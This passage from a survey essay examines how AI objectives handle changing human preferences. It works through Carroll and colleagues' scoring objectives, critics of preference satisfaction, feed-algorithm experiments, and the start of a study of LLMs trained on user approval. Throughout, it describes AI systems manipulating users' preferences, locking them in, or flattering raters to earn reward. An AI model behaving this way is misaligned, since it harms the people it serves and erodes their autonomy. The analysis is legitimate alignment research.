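| Bounded influence | Limit how far her preferences depart from a baseline | Δ(t) ≤ δ_max at every step, and Σ Δ(t) ≤ B |
| Epistemic integrity | Avoid making the factual beliefs behind her preferences less accurate | expected error(t+1) ≤ error(t) |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | Keep her options open when it is unsure what she wants | None given |

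Here D_coh(t) measures the conflict between her layers at time t, and D_refl measures how dissatisfied she is with the whole course of events τ, judged by her final preferences θ_T. Δ(t) is the distance between her expected preferences under the machine's policy and under the baseline policy. The discount factor γ can reduce the weight of later conflict, and designers set the limits ε_coh, ε_refl, δ_max and B.

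The conditions can make up for one another's weaknesses. The woman the machine made afraid of cities will be glad she stayed in her home town, so reflective endorsement alone wouldn't protect her. But epistemic integrity rules out the plan if it gives her a false picture of city life, and bounded influence rules it out if it changes her too much. Because Δ(t) always compares her with the baseline, the machine can't get around the limit by changing her in many small steps.

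Bounded influence is difficult to apply to changes that ought to last. Suppose a girl's attitude to music is 1 if she loves it and 0 if she doesn't. Piano lessons raise the expected value from 0.1 to 0.4, so Δ(t) is 0.3. If this difference lasts, it is added to the total every week, and an allowance of B = 15 runs out after 50 weeks. Any lasting change would eventually exceed any fixed allowance. Kanwal and Tran suggest that in education the baseline might be a human tutor instead of no intervention. The lessons would then be acceptable if they changed her about as much as a tutor would, but only because the designers had already decided that a tutor's influence was acceptable.

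The condition also compares averages, which can hide large changes. Suppose a political moderate is at 0 on a scale from −1 to 1, and a machine turns her into an extremist on one side or the other with equal probability. Her expected position is still 0, so Δ(t) is 0. Carroll and colleagues define influence by comparing the full range of possible outcomes, which would reveal the change.

These faults could be repaired, since Kanwal and Tran present the mathematics as a sketch and leave the distances, limits and baseline open. They report no experiments. They acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention doesn't suit addiction, where a machine may have to intervene to preserve someone's agency. The meta-preference of the smoker who wants to quit supports that intervention, but designers would have to decide whether addiction had distorted the contented smoker's preferences.

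Kanwal and Tran accept that their conditions are "not uniquely correct" and reflect value judgements. They argue that once a model includes changing preferences, someone has to judge which changes are improvements, and that designers should make these judgements openly rather than leave them hidden in a measure of engagement. But this departs from Russell's first principle, under which the machine's only objective is to realise human preferences. Kanwal and Tran's measure of well-being also includes objective aspects of a good life, so a machine might help the contented smoker to quit for the sake of his health, even though he has never wanted to.

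## Critics who reject preference satisfaction as the aim

Several critics think that satisfying preferences is the wrong aim, some of them partly because preferences change. They can draw on Russell's own definitions. In *Human Compatible*, Russell says that "beneficial" has no meaning unless people care about what happens, and he takes caring to mean having roughly coherent and more or less stable preferences about the future. If someone's preferences aren't stable, it is unclear what benefiting her means, and tracking her preferences better wouldn't make it clear.

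### Preferences as evidence of something else

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) develop this argument most fully in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. They call preference a "thin" concept because it leaves out why a person ranks one option above another. People construct their preferences from values such as health, beauty and honesty. In their model, a person evaluates her options by each value separately, combines these evaluations as far as she can, and then acts.

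Sometimes the values can't be combined. For example, someone may have to choose between staying in a democracy, where she risks severe poverty, and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may neither prefer one option nor be indifferent between them. A single utility function can't represent this gap in her preferences, because it gives every option a number.

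When someone's preferences change because she has learned something, a machine can aim at what she would want if she knew more. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept this as a partial solution. But people also change through drift, deliberate decisions, transformative experiences or adaptation to an oppressive environment, and then their later preferences are no better informed than their earlier ones. A machine that serves whatever someone wants at the moment may still manipulate her, and one that weighs her past, present and future selves treats her as a series of moments rather than one person. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that preferences can't settle which preferences a machine should serve. They would have it aim at a standard beyond preferences and treat preferences as evidence.

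The last step is open to question. An election needs a rule for counting votes, and that rule can't come from the count itself, but the point of the election is still to do what voters want. Russell could likewise say that a rule for handling changes of preference is part of serving preferences. This is plausible if the rule only breaks occasional ties, but less plausible if designers also need it to decide whether the gambler and the monk changed in acceptable ways, because the rule would then determine most of what the machine does for them.

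### Respecting a choice or serving a ranking

The philosopher Ava Thomas Wright bases her objection on Immanuel Kant's idea of "humanity", the capacity to act out of respect for moral law. A person with this capacity can keep a promise because breaking it would be wrong, whatever she feels inclined to do. In *Humanity Compatible AI*, Wright therefore wants machines to interpret people's behaviour as efforts to act autonomously, whereas Russell wants machines to interpret it as people's efforts to reach a life they rank highly.

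Wright's main example is a patient who refuses the treatment he needs because he fears it. She argues that the economists' model can explain his refusal only as a mistake that he would correct with better information. She finds it more plausible that he knows what he ought to do and is giving in to fear.

Suppose a man who fears a treatment scores his life at 10 if he freely agrees to it, 6 if a machine tricks him into it and 4 if he goes without. A machine that maximizes his score will first try to persuade him. If that fails, it will trick him, because 6 is more than 4. If he scored being tricked at 3, the machine would leave him untreated, but it would still treat his refusal as an obstacle to the best outcome. Wright objects that such a machine treats his rational agency merely as a means. Her Kantian machine would first respect his refusal, rather than assume that he "really" chose the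 treatment, and only then help him overcome his fear.

The claim about mistakes is too strong as a criticism of Russell. He says that the woman who wishes she wanted less cake has the right preference but needs help acting on it, and he could say the same of the patient. But Wright's worry would remain, because this answer gives the machine a reason to get the patient treated whatever the patient says.

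Her principle is also fairly clear about what the machine should do when someone's tastes change. It supports the engineer in his work, and if he freely decides to stay at the monastery, it helps him settle there, without having to compare the engineer's 10 with the monk's 12. It never makes a woman afraid of cities so that she becomes attached to her home town, even if she would be content afterwards, because that would bypass her choice.

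The difficulty returns when a person's choices conflict. Alice told her assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food, and now she asks for a burger. Since Wright's machine respects the patient's refusal even though it comes from fear, it should presumably order the burger even if Alice is giving in to a craving. But then it ignores her earlier instruction, which was also a free choice. A Kantian could reply that people can bind themselves. The machine would then need a rule for when an earlier choice binds a later self, which is what Parfit's young socialist and the older man he became disagree about.

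### What there is reason to want

Wright and Sparks (2023), in *Toward Substantive Models of Rational Agency in the Design of Autonomous AI*, want machines to judge which ends are worth pursuing. They welcome Russell's move away from fixed objectives but think he should have gone further. In their view, a machine that skilfully pursues pointless ends isn't really intelligent, even if people want those ends. Tasioulas (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*, also criticises the focus on satisfying preferences, which he attributes to an "optimizing mindset" among computer scientists and economists.

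Bob's scores could be the same for conspiracy videos and violin practice, so the scores alone could not explain why the practice is better. A machine that responds to reasons can explain it, because the videos mislead Bob and the practice teaches him a skill. Those reasons hold whichever version of Bob is consulted.

However, what someone has reason to do can also change with her commitments. Once the monk has taken his vows, he has a reason to stay in the monastery that the engineer never had. To decide whether the engineer should take vows, the machine has to judge which life is better, and people have disagreed about that for centuries. A machine that judges ends for itself could also override people for their own good. The patient has good reason to accept the treatment, so the machine must understand equally well the reasons not to force it on him.

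### The standards of a good assistant

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues try to avoid such general judgements. They doubt that designers can turn an abstract idea of what is morally right into instructions, so they propose that each machine should meet the standards appropriate to its role. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and a general-purpose assistant should live up to the ideal of a good assistant. They suggest that such an assistant would:

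- recognise that it is uncertain what a person wants, and avoid assuming that her preferences in one setting apply in another;
- help her make an informed decision when her options seem incomparable, without taking a view on which is better;
- understand the values behind her requests, which can take priority over the requests themselves, and let those values change in acceptable ways without manipulating or restricting them;
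- respect other people, and possibly refuse to harm them on her behalf.

These critics argue that developers already train AI on something like a standard for good answers, rather than on users' tastes. Many chatbots learn from people who compare different answers to the same question. Developers often call these comparisons human preferences, but they usually ask people which answer is more helpful, truthful or harmless, not which one they would enjoy. Such a standard doesn't change whenever one user's tastes do.

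When the engineer asks about the monastery, a good assistant would tell him what it knows, leave the decision to him and help him with whichever life he chose. Thinking in terms of roles also makes sense of cases that the inaction baseline handled badly, because the same amount of influence can be right in one role and wrong in another. People expect a piano teacher to change how a girl feels about music, but they don't want a shopping assistant to turn her into a gambler.

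The criticism comes partly from inside Russell's programme, since Carroll co-wrote the paper in the same year as the work on the dynamic-reward model. The paper also keeps much of the assistance game. The assistant still has to learn what each user prefers, but those preferences no longer determine what counts as good assistance. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues offer their proposals as a research agenda and don't claim a decisive argument for any of them.

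They also have a technical suggestion for removing the incentive to manipulate. Suppose an assistant maximises

Σ R(s_t, c_t),

where c_t is the context at step t, such as the user's current instruction. It then gains by steering her towards instructions that are easy to carry out. If it scores 8 for an easy task and 5 for a hard one, persuading a student to set it ten easy tasks instead of ten hard ones raises its total from 50 to 80. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would let the assistant rank two courses of events only if the contexts are the same and change at the same times in both. It would still do each task as well as it could, but would have no consistent tendency to bring about one series of tasks rather than another.

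Designers might try treating a person's tastes the same way, so that the assistant didn't rank a life in which she becomes a gambler against one in which she doesn't. It would then gain nothing by making her a gambler. But it would also have no reason to avoid doing so by accident, or to offer a girl piano lessons because she might come to love music. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues admit it is unclear how to build such gaps into an assistant's preferences at scale.

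### When the standards change

The ideal of a good assistant lets a person's values change in "acceptable" ways, so it relies on the distinction between legitimate and illegitimate change that Ammann tries to draw. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't obvious how to draw this distinction. Putting values ahead of requests raises a similar problem. If Alice values her health, a good assistant can remind her of this when she asks for fast food. But if she has cared less and less about her health for five years, the assistant has to decide whether her values have changed or she has grown tired of living up to them.

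Roles change too, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues expect machines to adapt as the standards for them evolve. They want everyone with a stake in an AI system to negotiate its standards. This offers some protection, because a machine couldn't change a standard by persuading one user. It would have to persuade many people, who can also argue about the standard in public.

A company whose assistant talks to hundreds of millions of people might change what most people accept from an assistant. Suppose 40% of people now think an assistant may decide which news they see, and 70% approve after ten years of using assistants that do so. If the standard for judging assistants depends on what most people accept, the assistants have helped to change that standard. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also allow standards that people would agree to hypothetically, but someone would still have to decide whether this means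 people as they were before those ten years or after them.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that when people can't agree, each party can often run its own AI system, as long as this does little harm to others. The engineer and the monk can't do this because they share one life.

### Russell's answers

Russell has responded to a related complaint, made in an essay in *Noema* magazine, that no single set of values suits all people. He protested, as Gardels reports in *Human-Compatible AI*, that nobody he knows of in the field wants to put such a set into a machine. He uses "value" to mean how desirable something is, "from pizza to paradise". He considers it a mistake to put values into machines, because they are so hard to get exactly right and getting them wrong could be catastrophic. Instead, he wants machines to predict which life each person would prefer, if necessary with billions of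 separate models.

This challenge to the critics is fair, since whoever writes the standards for a role or decides what counts as a good reason may get it wrong. But designers who make a machine serve preferences are putting in a value too. Russell's reply also deals only with differences between people. A machine can use one model for an American and another for a Chinese person, but it can't predict which life the engineer would prefer until someone decides whether the engineer's or the monk's answer counts.

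Russell also told Gardels that a machine could respect many different values by maximising the sum of everyone's utilities, with trade-offs where people's preferences conflict. He added that if someone's religion requires killing you, your right to life wins "every time". Maximising the sum doesn't guarantee this. If a thousand believers each gain 1 unit of utility from a killing and the victim loses 500, the killing raises the total. Russell accepts that there is an upper limit on how much a religious belief can count. But if that limit holds however many people share the belief, it is the kind of standard his critics want, and it doesn't come from the sum.

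Russell can reply to Wright that he uses "preferences" broadly, to include morality and the freedom to decide for oneself. In 80,000 Hours' *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe and a new approach*, he denies that his approach would eliminate human autonomy. He argues that people don't want to become helpless in the long run, so a well-designed machine would sometimes refuse to tie their shoelaces, as parents do with a child. The comparison is unlikely to reassure Wright, who objects that a preference-serving machine would treat the patient like a child.

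This answer also depends on people continuing to want autonomy. Russell told 80,000 Hours that scientific curiosity emerged over thousands of years of culture and isn't natural to humans, and that the rewards for learning might disappear quickly once people no longer need skills. He cites E. M. Forster's story "The Machine Stops", in which everyone is looked after and almost nobody does anything useful, and says such a future would be a disaster.

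But the people in that future might be content, in which case it would not be a disaster by their own preferences. Russell can still condemn it by the preferences of people today, who would hate to see their descendants live like that, but he would have to explain why today's preferences should prevail. Wright similarly fears that machines may help people become "happy animals", and she can object even if nobody minds by the time it happens.

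## How the candidate objectives behave on the same cases

Someone who thinks today's preferences should prevail over later ones still has to write that choice into a formula a machine can follow. In their 2024 paper on the dynamic-reward model, Carroll and colleagues wrote out eight such formulas and worked out what each would make a machine do in the same small cases. As in their analysis of Bob, they assumed that the machine has full information about people's preferences and how they change.

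### The eight objectives

Each course of events lasts H steps, numbered from 0 to H − 1. A person has preferences θ_t at step t, and θ_H once the last step is over. Five of the objectives differ mainly in whose scores they add up. The machine maximises the expected value of:

- Σ R_θ₀(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) under initial scoring, which judges every step by the preferences she starts with;
- Σ R_θ_t(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) under momentary scoring, which judges each step by the preferences she has at that step;
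- Σ R_θ_H(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) under final scoring, which judges every step by the preferences she ends up with;
- Σ R_θ*(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) under privileged scoring, where θ* is a single set of preferences that the designers consider correct;
- R_θ_t(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) under the one-step objective, which looks only at the coming step.

Each objective has some appeal. Initial scoring gives the machine no credit for satisfying later preferences, so the machine seems to have no reason to change them. Momentary scoring lets people judge each moment as they live through it, and final scoring relies on hindsight, which often improves people's judgement. The one-step objective seems safe because a machine that ignores the future can't plan to change anyone. Privileged scoring suits designers who are convinced that one set of preferences is the right one. Yudkowsky's proposal, coherent extrapolated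 volition, is an example of privileged scoring.

Natural-shift scoring evaluates each step by the preferences the person would have had at that time if the machine had done nothing. The constrained objective uses momentary scoring but forbids any departure from the inaction baseline. The unanimity rule allows a policy only if every self the person could become rates it at least as highly as inaction.

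### Bob's case with the full values

Conspiracy videos make Bob a conspiracy theorist, and inaction returns him to his natural state. The earlier sums scored inaction at 0 for simplicity. Carroll and colleagues give full values for Diana and her exercise, a case they describe as mathematically identical. With those values, natural Bob scores inaction at 10 and a video at −100, while the conspiracy theorist scores inaction at −100 and a video at 100. If Bob starts in his natural state, the totals over three steps are:

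| Objective | Never show the videos | Always show them |
|---|---|---|
| Initial scoring | 30 | −300 |
| Momentary scoring | 30 | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 |
| Final scoring | 30 | 300 |
| Privileged scoring, by natural Bob | 30 | −300 |
| Privileged scoring, by the conspiracy theorist | −300 | 300 |
| One-step objective, first step only | 10 | −100 |

Under momentary scoring, the videos score −100 against 10 for inaction over one step, and 0 against 20 over two. They win from three steps on, and each further step widens the gap by 90. Two tables in the paper's appendix give a lower threshold, but these totals don't support it. Under final scoring, a single video is enough to beat inaction, by 100 to 10, because the man judges the video by the preferences it gave him.

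A defender of momentary scoring might say that if natural Bob dreads spending years as a conspiracy theorist, he should score the first video at −10,000, and the machine would then leave him alone for a long time. Carroll and colleagues answer that the conspiracy theorist could raise his own scores in return, and natural Bob could lower his again, without end. They compare this to strategic voting. The defender could insist that both score honestly, but someone would then have to work out what an honest score is for two selves who share no scale.

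In another of their examples, the person's selves agree. In her ordinary state, she scores inaction at 5 and the machine's influence at 0. In her influenced state, she scores them at 25 and 20, so both selves prefer inaction by 5 points. Over five steps, inaction earns 5 × 5 = 25 by momentary scoring. Influencing her for four steps and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 20 + 20 + 25 = 85, so a machine maximizing this total does what neither self wants. The higher scores may mean that she is happier in the influenced state, but only if a point means the same in both states. Carroll and colleagues would rather respect a judgement on which all her selves agree.

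### How initial scoring locks preferences in

Initial scoring protects Bob in the table because he happens to start in his natural state. If he is already a conspiracy theorist when the machine learns his preferences, every video counts as 100 from then on. He might drift back to his natural state by chance and want the videos to stop, but the machine would show him another and turn him back into a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. They adapted the term from "value lock-in", which other writers use for the worry that advanced AI could freeze the values of a whole society.

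Lock-in can also do harm without manipulation. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot whose developers learn a patient's initial preferences and train it to satisfy them over many conversations. If the patient initially approves of his unhealthy habits of thought, the chatbot will encourage them, even if he would later have questioned them on his own.

Relearning the preferences of Bob the conspiracy theorist every few months wouldn't necessarily solve the problem. When the machine asks him what he wants now, he says he wants more videos.

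Carroll and colleagues also describe how lock-in could arise in *Overcooked*, a video game in which a person and a robot make soup together. The person puts onions in pots and delivers finished soups on plates. Besides the 25 points for each soup, she gets θ points of enjoyment for each onion and 1 − θ for each plate. Doing a job makes her like it more, so θ rises to (1 + θ)/2 after an onion and falls to θ/2 after a plate.

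Suppose she starts at θ = 0 and cares only about plates. If she puts one onion in a pot on her way across the kitchen, θ rises to 1/2 and she will want to spend more of her time on onions. By her starting preferences that time is worth less, so under initial scoring the robot gains by blocking her way to the pot, even when the onion would have raised their score. Under momentary and final scoring, the robot instead blocks the plates until she gives up and learns to like onions. A soup takes three onions but only one plate, so someone who loves onions can get 3 points of enjoyment from each soup, while someone who loves plates can get only 1.

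### Derek the would-be poet

Initial scoring can lock a person's preferences in, which at least keeps him as he was. It can also drive him away from the preferences it is based on, as the case of Derek shows. Derek longs to be a poet, whether or not poetry would make him happy, but he would score each step of that life at −10 once he led it.

The remaining numbers are only illustrative. Suppose ambitious Derek scores each step as a poet at 10 and each step without poetry at 0. The first step, on which the assistant gets him started, is also worth 0. If the assistant stops encouraging him, he gives up writing and his old ambition returns.

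Over ten steps, initial scoring gives constant encouragement 90 (nine steps at 10 each) and inaction 0, so the assistant makes Derek a poet and keeps him one, even though this destroys the ambition he started with. By the scores Derek holds during those nine steps, they total −90. Changing each −10 to −1,000 would not change the assistant's choice, because initial scoring never counts the unhappy poet's scores. Natural-shift scoring has the same result.

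Momentary scoring, which did so badly with Bob, gets Derek right. Encouragement scores −90 and inaction 0, so the assistant leaves him alone.

Final scoring produces the strangest plan. The assistant encourages Derek for nine steps and stops on the tenth. His ambition then returns in time for the final judgement, and he scores his years of misery at 90. If the assistant had encouraged him to the end, he would have been an unhappy poet at the final judgement and scored those years at −90.

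Under privileged scoring, the result depends on which Derek the designers pick. They might well pick the ambitious one, since he isn't deceived or addicted and has wanted this for years, in which case the assistant makes him miserable. Carroll and colleagues list the assistant as encouraging him under the one-step objective too. With the numbers used here, the policies would tie under that objective because the first step is worth 0 either way, but when several policies tie, they list the one that looks least desirable.

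Relearning preferences at every step would help Derek more than it helped Bob. As an unhappy poet, Derek would say he wants to stop, and an assistant that used his new preferences would let him. But his ambition would then return, and the assistant would start him off again.

### The verdicts side by side

| Objective | What the machine does to Bob | What it does to Derek | Main fault |
|---|---|---|---|
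| Initial scoring | Leaves him alone, or keeps him a conspiracy theorist if he starts as one | Makes him a poet | Locks preferences in and ignores later misery |
| Momentary scoring | Makes him a conspiracy theorist if there are three steps or more | Leaves him alone | Rewards turning people into selves who give higher scores |
| Final scoring | Makes him a conspiracy theorist even in one step | Makes him a poet and stops at the last step | Ignores every self but the last |
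| Privileged scoring | Depends on which Bob the designers pick | Makes him a poet if they pick his ambition | Someone has to pick, and the machine may still change the preferences they picked |
| One-step objective | Leaves him alone, or keeps him a conspiracy theorist if he is one already | Gets him writing | Allows influence that pays at once, and makes the machine less capable |
| Natural-shift scoring | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet | Can't count an improvement on the preferences he would have had anyway |
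| Constrained objective | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | Forbids welcome changes too |
| Unanimity rule | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | Lets any possible self veto a change |

Only the constrained objective and the unanimity rule leave both men alone whatever the designers pick. But a machine that was switched off would do equally well, so these two cases can't show the drawback of caution. Diana's case was supposed to show it, since both objectives leave her tired on her couch.

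Yet Carroll and colleagues' own ratings of the machine's behaviour are milder than their conclusion. They rate leaving Diana alone as more or less acceptable, and nudging her to exercise as hard to assess. They don't rate either cautious objective's behaviour as undesirable in any of their five cases. They say these ratings are value judgements and that readers may object to them. Their complaint about caution therefore depends less on the cases than on the point that teaching and therapy are meant to change people, and that point seems right.

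Bob's and Diana's cases have the same structure, which also supports an argument about objectives beyond the eight compared. Any rule that uses only the states, actions and scores must treat Bob and Diana alike. If the machine ought to leave Bob alone and encourage Diana, every such rule gets at least one of the two cases wrong.

Carroll and colleagues accept that their argument partly relies on leaving out information the machine could be given, for instance that the videos are false and that exercise is healthy, but they doubt that anyone could supply everything relevant. The designers of an exercise app can choose a suitable objective by hand, but a social media feed affects people's hobbies, travel plans and politics, and its designers can't foresee every conflict between what a user wants now and what they will want later.

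Pettigrew's weighted sum isn't among the eight, but it can be applied to Bob's case by having each of his selves at the three steps score all three steps. If the machine always shows the videos, natural Bob gives this −300 and the two later selves give it 300 each, so with equal weights the average is 100. If it never shows them, all three selves are natural and the average is 30. The weighted sum therefore favors showing the videos, which would make Bob a conspiracy theorist, unless his first self has a weight of at least 0.45.

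Carroll and colleagues raise a different doubt about the weights. Natural Bob's scores presumably already reflect how little he cares about one day being a happy conspiracy theorist, so it is unclear why that later self should also get a separate weight.

### Which objective current training resembles

Developers don't usually say which of a person's changing preferences a system's reward function represents. Carroll and colleagues try to work this out from when people give their feedback:

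- Recommender systems that plan ahead resemble momentary scoring, because each click counts as a reward by the preferences the user has when she clicks.
- Methods that first learn a reward function and then train a machine to maximise it over long interactions resemble initial scoring. So does inverse reinforcement learning, if demonstrating a task doesn't change the person's preferences.
- The original form of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people watched clips of a machine's behaviour and then said which they preferred, resembles final scoring.
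- Most recommender systems in use when they wrote resemble the one-step objective, because they choose the next item by the response they predict to it.
- Methods that try to correct people's feedback for bias resemble privileged scoring.

The constrained objective and the unanimity rule are Carroll and colleagues' own proposals, and they match no existing method to either.

The matching is loose. For chatbots trained on people's comparisons of complete replies, it depends on what counts as a step. If a step is a token, the fragment of text a language model produces at a time, the rater judges all the steps after reading the last one, which resembles final scoring. If a step is a whole reply, the same training resembles the one-step objective. These objectives can lead to different behavior: under final scoring the system shows natural Bob the videos, and under the one-step objective it doesn't.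 Predicting what a chatbot would do from the match therefore requires first settling what counts as a step.

Carroll and colleagues use the first reading to explain why chatbots flatter people. On this reading, a reply can earn a good rating by winning the rater over. They admit that the reading is a stretch, since it requires assuming that every token can change the rater's preferences and that her state of mind resets before she reads the next reply.

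The matches also depend on three general assumptions:

1. Whatever the machine observes is enough to reveal the person's θ.
2. People with the same θ in the same circumstances change in the same way.
3. Training covers the full range of people and situations that the machine will meet later.

A recommender with years of a user's history might come close to meeting the first assumption. The assumption is less plausible when paid raters judge conversations they took no part in. The machine then gains by influencing the raters, not necessarily the users. Where the assumptions fail, the learned reward function mixes the judgements of many people at many moments. This amounts to privileged scoring with a θ* that nobody chose and perhaps nobody has. Carroll and colleagues think such a mixture is unlikely to strike the right balance by accident, so they regard their matches as a favourable interpretation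 of current methods.

Even a system that looks like a clear case of the one-step objective may not be one. In 2016 YouTube chose each recommendation by how long it predicted the user would go on watching in that session. Carroll and colleagues describe a simplified version of how such a system develops:

1. It recommends whichever video has the longest predicted session.
2. The company records how long the sessions really last.
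3. It retrains the prediction on these records, and the cycle starts again.

The system never plans beyond its next recommendation, but its predictions come to reflect how its later recommendations affect the user, and each round improves on the last. Carroll and colleagues argue that if the predictions are accurate enough, the system ends up behaving like one that plans for the whole session, so its effective horizon is as long as the period it measures. Real predictions are noisier, and companies also filter recommendations for variety. Carroll and colleagues leave open how much this weakens the effect.

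### How much the cases prove

Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either err towards undesirable influence or are too cautious, and that a straightforward solution may not exist. They describe their cases as "proofs of existence". One counterexample is enough to refute the claim that an objective is always safe, but the cases don't show how common such failures are.

These verdicts depend on facts about people that the examples stipulate, such as that one video is enough to convert Bob. If it took fifty, and he scored each at −100, momentary scoring would favour showing them only over a horizon of at least 112 steps. The verdicts also describe the best possible policy under each objective, which a system trained on real data may never find. Carroll and colleagues treat it as an open question whether current recommenders learn harmful long-term strategies.

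*Constructive Alignment* extends the criticism of initial scoring. Kanwal and Tran argue that if preferences change, a machine that serves a snapshot of them may misrepresent a person's longer-term commitments. They add that it is unclear which of a person's layers of preference should have authority. A young Derek who longs to write but also wants a quiet life would then pose a problem at step 0, before his preferences have changed. The argument strengthens the theoretical case against using any single θ, but it provides no evidence of how often the objectives fail.

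To get such evidence, researchers would need to know how real people's preferences develop, and Carroll and colleagues sketch a way to find out. Researchers would recruit many people, group those in the same state of mind, and learn one reward function for each group. They would then use records of past interactions to estimate how people move from one state to another. With those estimates, they could run all eight objectives on more realistic cases than Bob's and Derek's.

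The procedure requires observing people's states of mind, which nobody can do directly. The closest work that Carroll and colleagues know of is their own earlier recommender experiment, whose users were simulated. Recommenders would also have already influenced any real users, so records from those users wouldn't show how preferences develop when the machine does nothing.

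## Evidence that AI systems change what people want

Real people may be harder to change than Bob. Whether strict limits on influence are worth their drawbacks depends on how much real AI systems change people and whether the systems' training encourages it.

Suppose a woman's news feed shows her a month of stories about burglary. If she comes to think that burglaries are rising, her beliefs have changed. If she reads more crime stories or buys a better lock, her behaviour has changed. Her preferences, θ, have changed only if she would now give up more for safety even if her beliefs were the same as before. Most experiments measure beliefs and behaviour over a few weeks. Many also measure attitudes, such as support for a policy, which combine beliefs with preferences.

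An AI system's ability to influence people also differs from its incentive to do so. If researchers instruct a chatbot to persuade people and it succeeds, they learn what it can do. To learn about its incentives, they have to reward it for something else, such as clicks or approval, and see whether it starts influencing people as a means to that reward.

### Russell's claim about predictable clickers

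Russell's main real-world example of AI changing people's preferences is social media. On the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast* (2019), he says that algorithms trained to maximise clicks learn to turn people into "predictable clickers" rather than to show them what they like. He argues that people at the extremes of the political spectrum are easier to predict, so the algorithms gradually move users' preferences towards one extreme.

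Suppose a moderate clicks on 5% of political stories from either side, while a partisan clicks on 12% of stories from her own side and none from the other. Once a feed has detected the partisan's side, it can show her only those stories and get 12 clicks per hundred, compared with 5 from the moderate. Over a long enough period, an algorithm can therefore get more clicks by turning moderates into partisans.

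Russell repeats the claim in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, where he adds more cautiously that the effect "may be contributing" to polarisation and extremism in many countries. His only reference there is a 2019 *Wired* article he wrote with Olaf Groth and Mark Nitzberg, in which they argue that algorithms need trials like those for new drugs. He gives no data in either place. To confirm the claim, researchers would have to show that feeds change users' preferences, that they push users towards extremes, and that they learned to do this because it earns more clicks.

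### Experiments on real feeds

During the 2020 US election, researchers working with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, changed the feeds of consenting users. Guess and colleagues replaced the usual algorithm with a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, 2023). Nyhan, Settle and colleagues showed users fewer posts from sources that shared their politics (*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, 2023).

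Later researchers worked without the platforms' cooperation. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, paid X users to switch the algorithm on or off. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, used a language model to identify hostile partisan posts on X and moved them up or down in users' feeds. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested five new rankings that favoured constructive posts, reliable news or content that appeals to both parties. Most of these experiments measured affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other.

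| Experiment | Platform and duration | Users | Effect on attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Facebook and Instagram, three months | 23,391 and 21,373 | None detected |
| Nyhan and colleagues | Facebook, three months | 23,377 | None detected |
| Gauthier and colleagues | X, seven weeks | 4,965 | Algorithm on: 0.12 standard deviations towards conservative positions. Algorithm off: none detected. Polarisation unchanged |
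| Piccardi and colleagues | X, ten days | 1,256 | Polarisation changed by about 2 points out of 100 |
| Stray and colleagues | Facebook, X and Reddit, six months | 9,386 | Polarisation fell by about 1.5 points out of 100 |

In the two Meta experiments, Guess and colleagues greatly reduced the time people spent on the platforms and changed what they saw, but participants' attitudes stayed the same. These results seem to count against Russell, though a feed's effects can continue after the feed changes. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) points out that an algorithm's recommendations may have shaped whom a person follows, and that ranking those accounts lower for a while doesn't undo this.

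Gauthier and colleagues found evidence of such a lasting effect. About a quarter of their participants had been using the chronological feed, and the researchers moved a random half of this group to the algorithm. After seven weeks, 25.2% of those moved called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed. The users who were moved were also more likely to follow conservative accounts (11.7% compared with 8.0%). Participants who had started with the algorithm and switched it off showed no comparable change in the other direction. They kept following the same accounts, so they still saw many of the same people's posts. However, people who had chosen the chronological feed may also have reacted differently for other reasons, such as a stronger wish to control what they see.

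The researchers also asked participants to rank policy issues, which comes closest to measuring preferences. The algorithm led people to give more priority to issues such as inflation, immigration and crime, but someone may rank crime higher because she now thinks there is more of it. The direction of the change doesn't fit Russell's account well either. If the algorithm pushed each user towards the nearest extreme, Democrats should have moved left, but their views hardly changed. The shift appeared mainly among Republicans and independents, although the sample was too small to compare the groups reliably.

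Stray and colleagues made participants feel warmer towards the other party and cooler towards their own, by an amount equal to about two and a half years of the long-term rise in polarisation in the United States. The effect was only 0.027 standard deviations on the researchers' main index, and it was one of three significant results among ten main outcomes. Piccardi and colleagues found a similar effect, which makes chance a less likely explanation. Participants also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms.

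In both experiments, researchers chose rankings they expected to affect polarisation. The results therefore show that a feed can change feelings, but not that a feed trained on clicks learns to do so. Stray and colleagues cite a field experiment by George Beknazar-Yuzbashev and coauthors in which toxic posts increased engagement. This gives a platform a reason to show such posts, but the finding doesn't show that the platform gains by making users like them more.

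When Stray and colleagues tested less polarising feeds, daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 minutes on X. If polarised users were always more profitable, one might expect use to fall on all three platforms. The experiment is only a weak test of that idea, because the new rankings changed the posts as well as the users. The clearest demonstrations that a recommender can learn to shift users' tastes to serve its objective used simulated users. They include Carroll and colleagues' experiment, which used random recommendations as a baseline.

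### Chatbots trained on users' approval

For language models, there is more direct evidence of an incentive. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model whose developers had already trained it to avoid harmful answers. They then repeated a simple cycle:

1. The model talks to many users.
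2. Each user gives it a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down.
3. Training makes the approved replies more likely and the disapproved ones less likely.

Other language models played the users. The researchers chose four settings in which users might approve of something that was bad for them:

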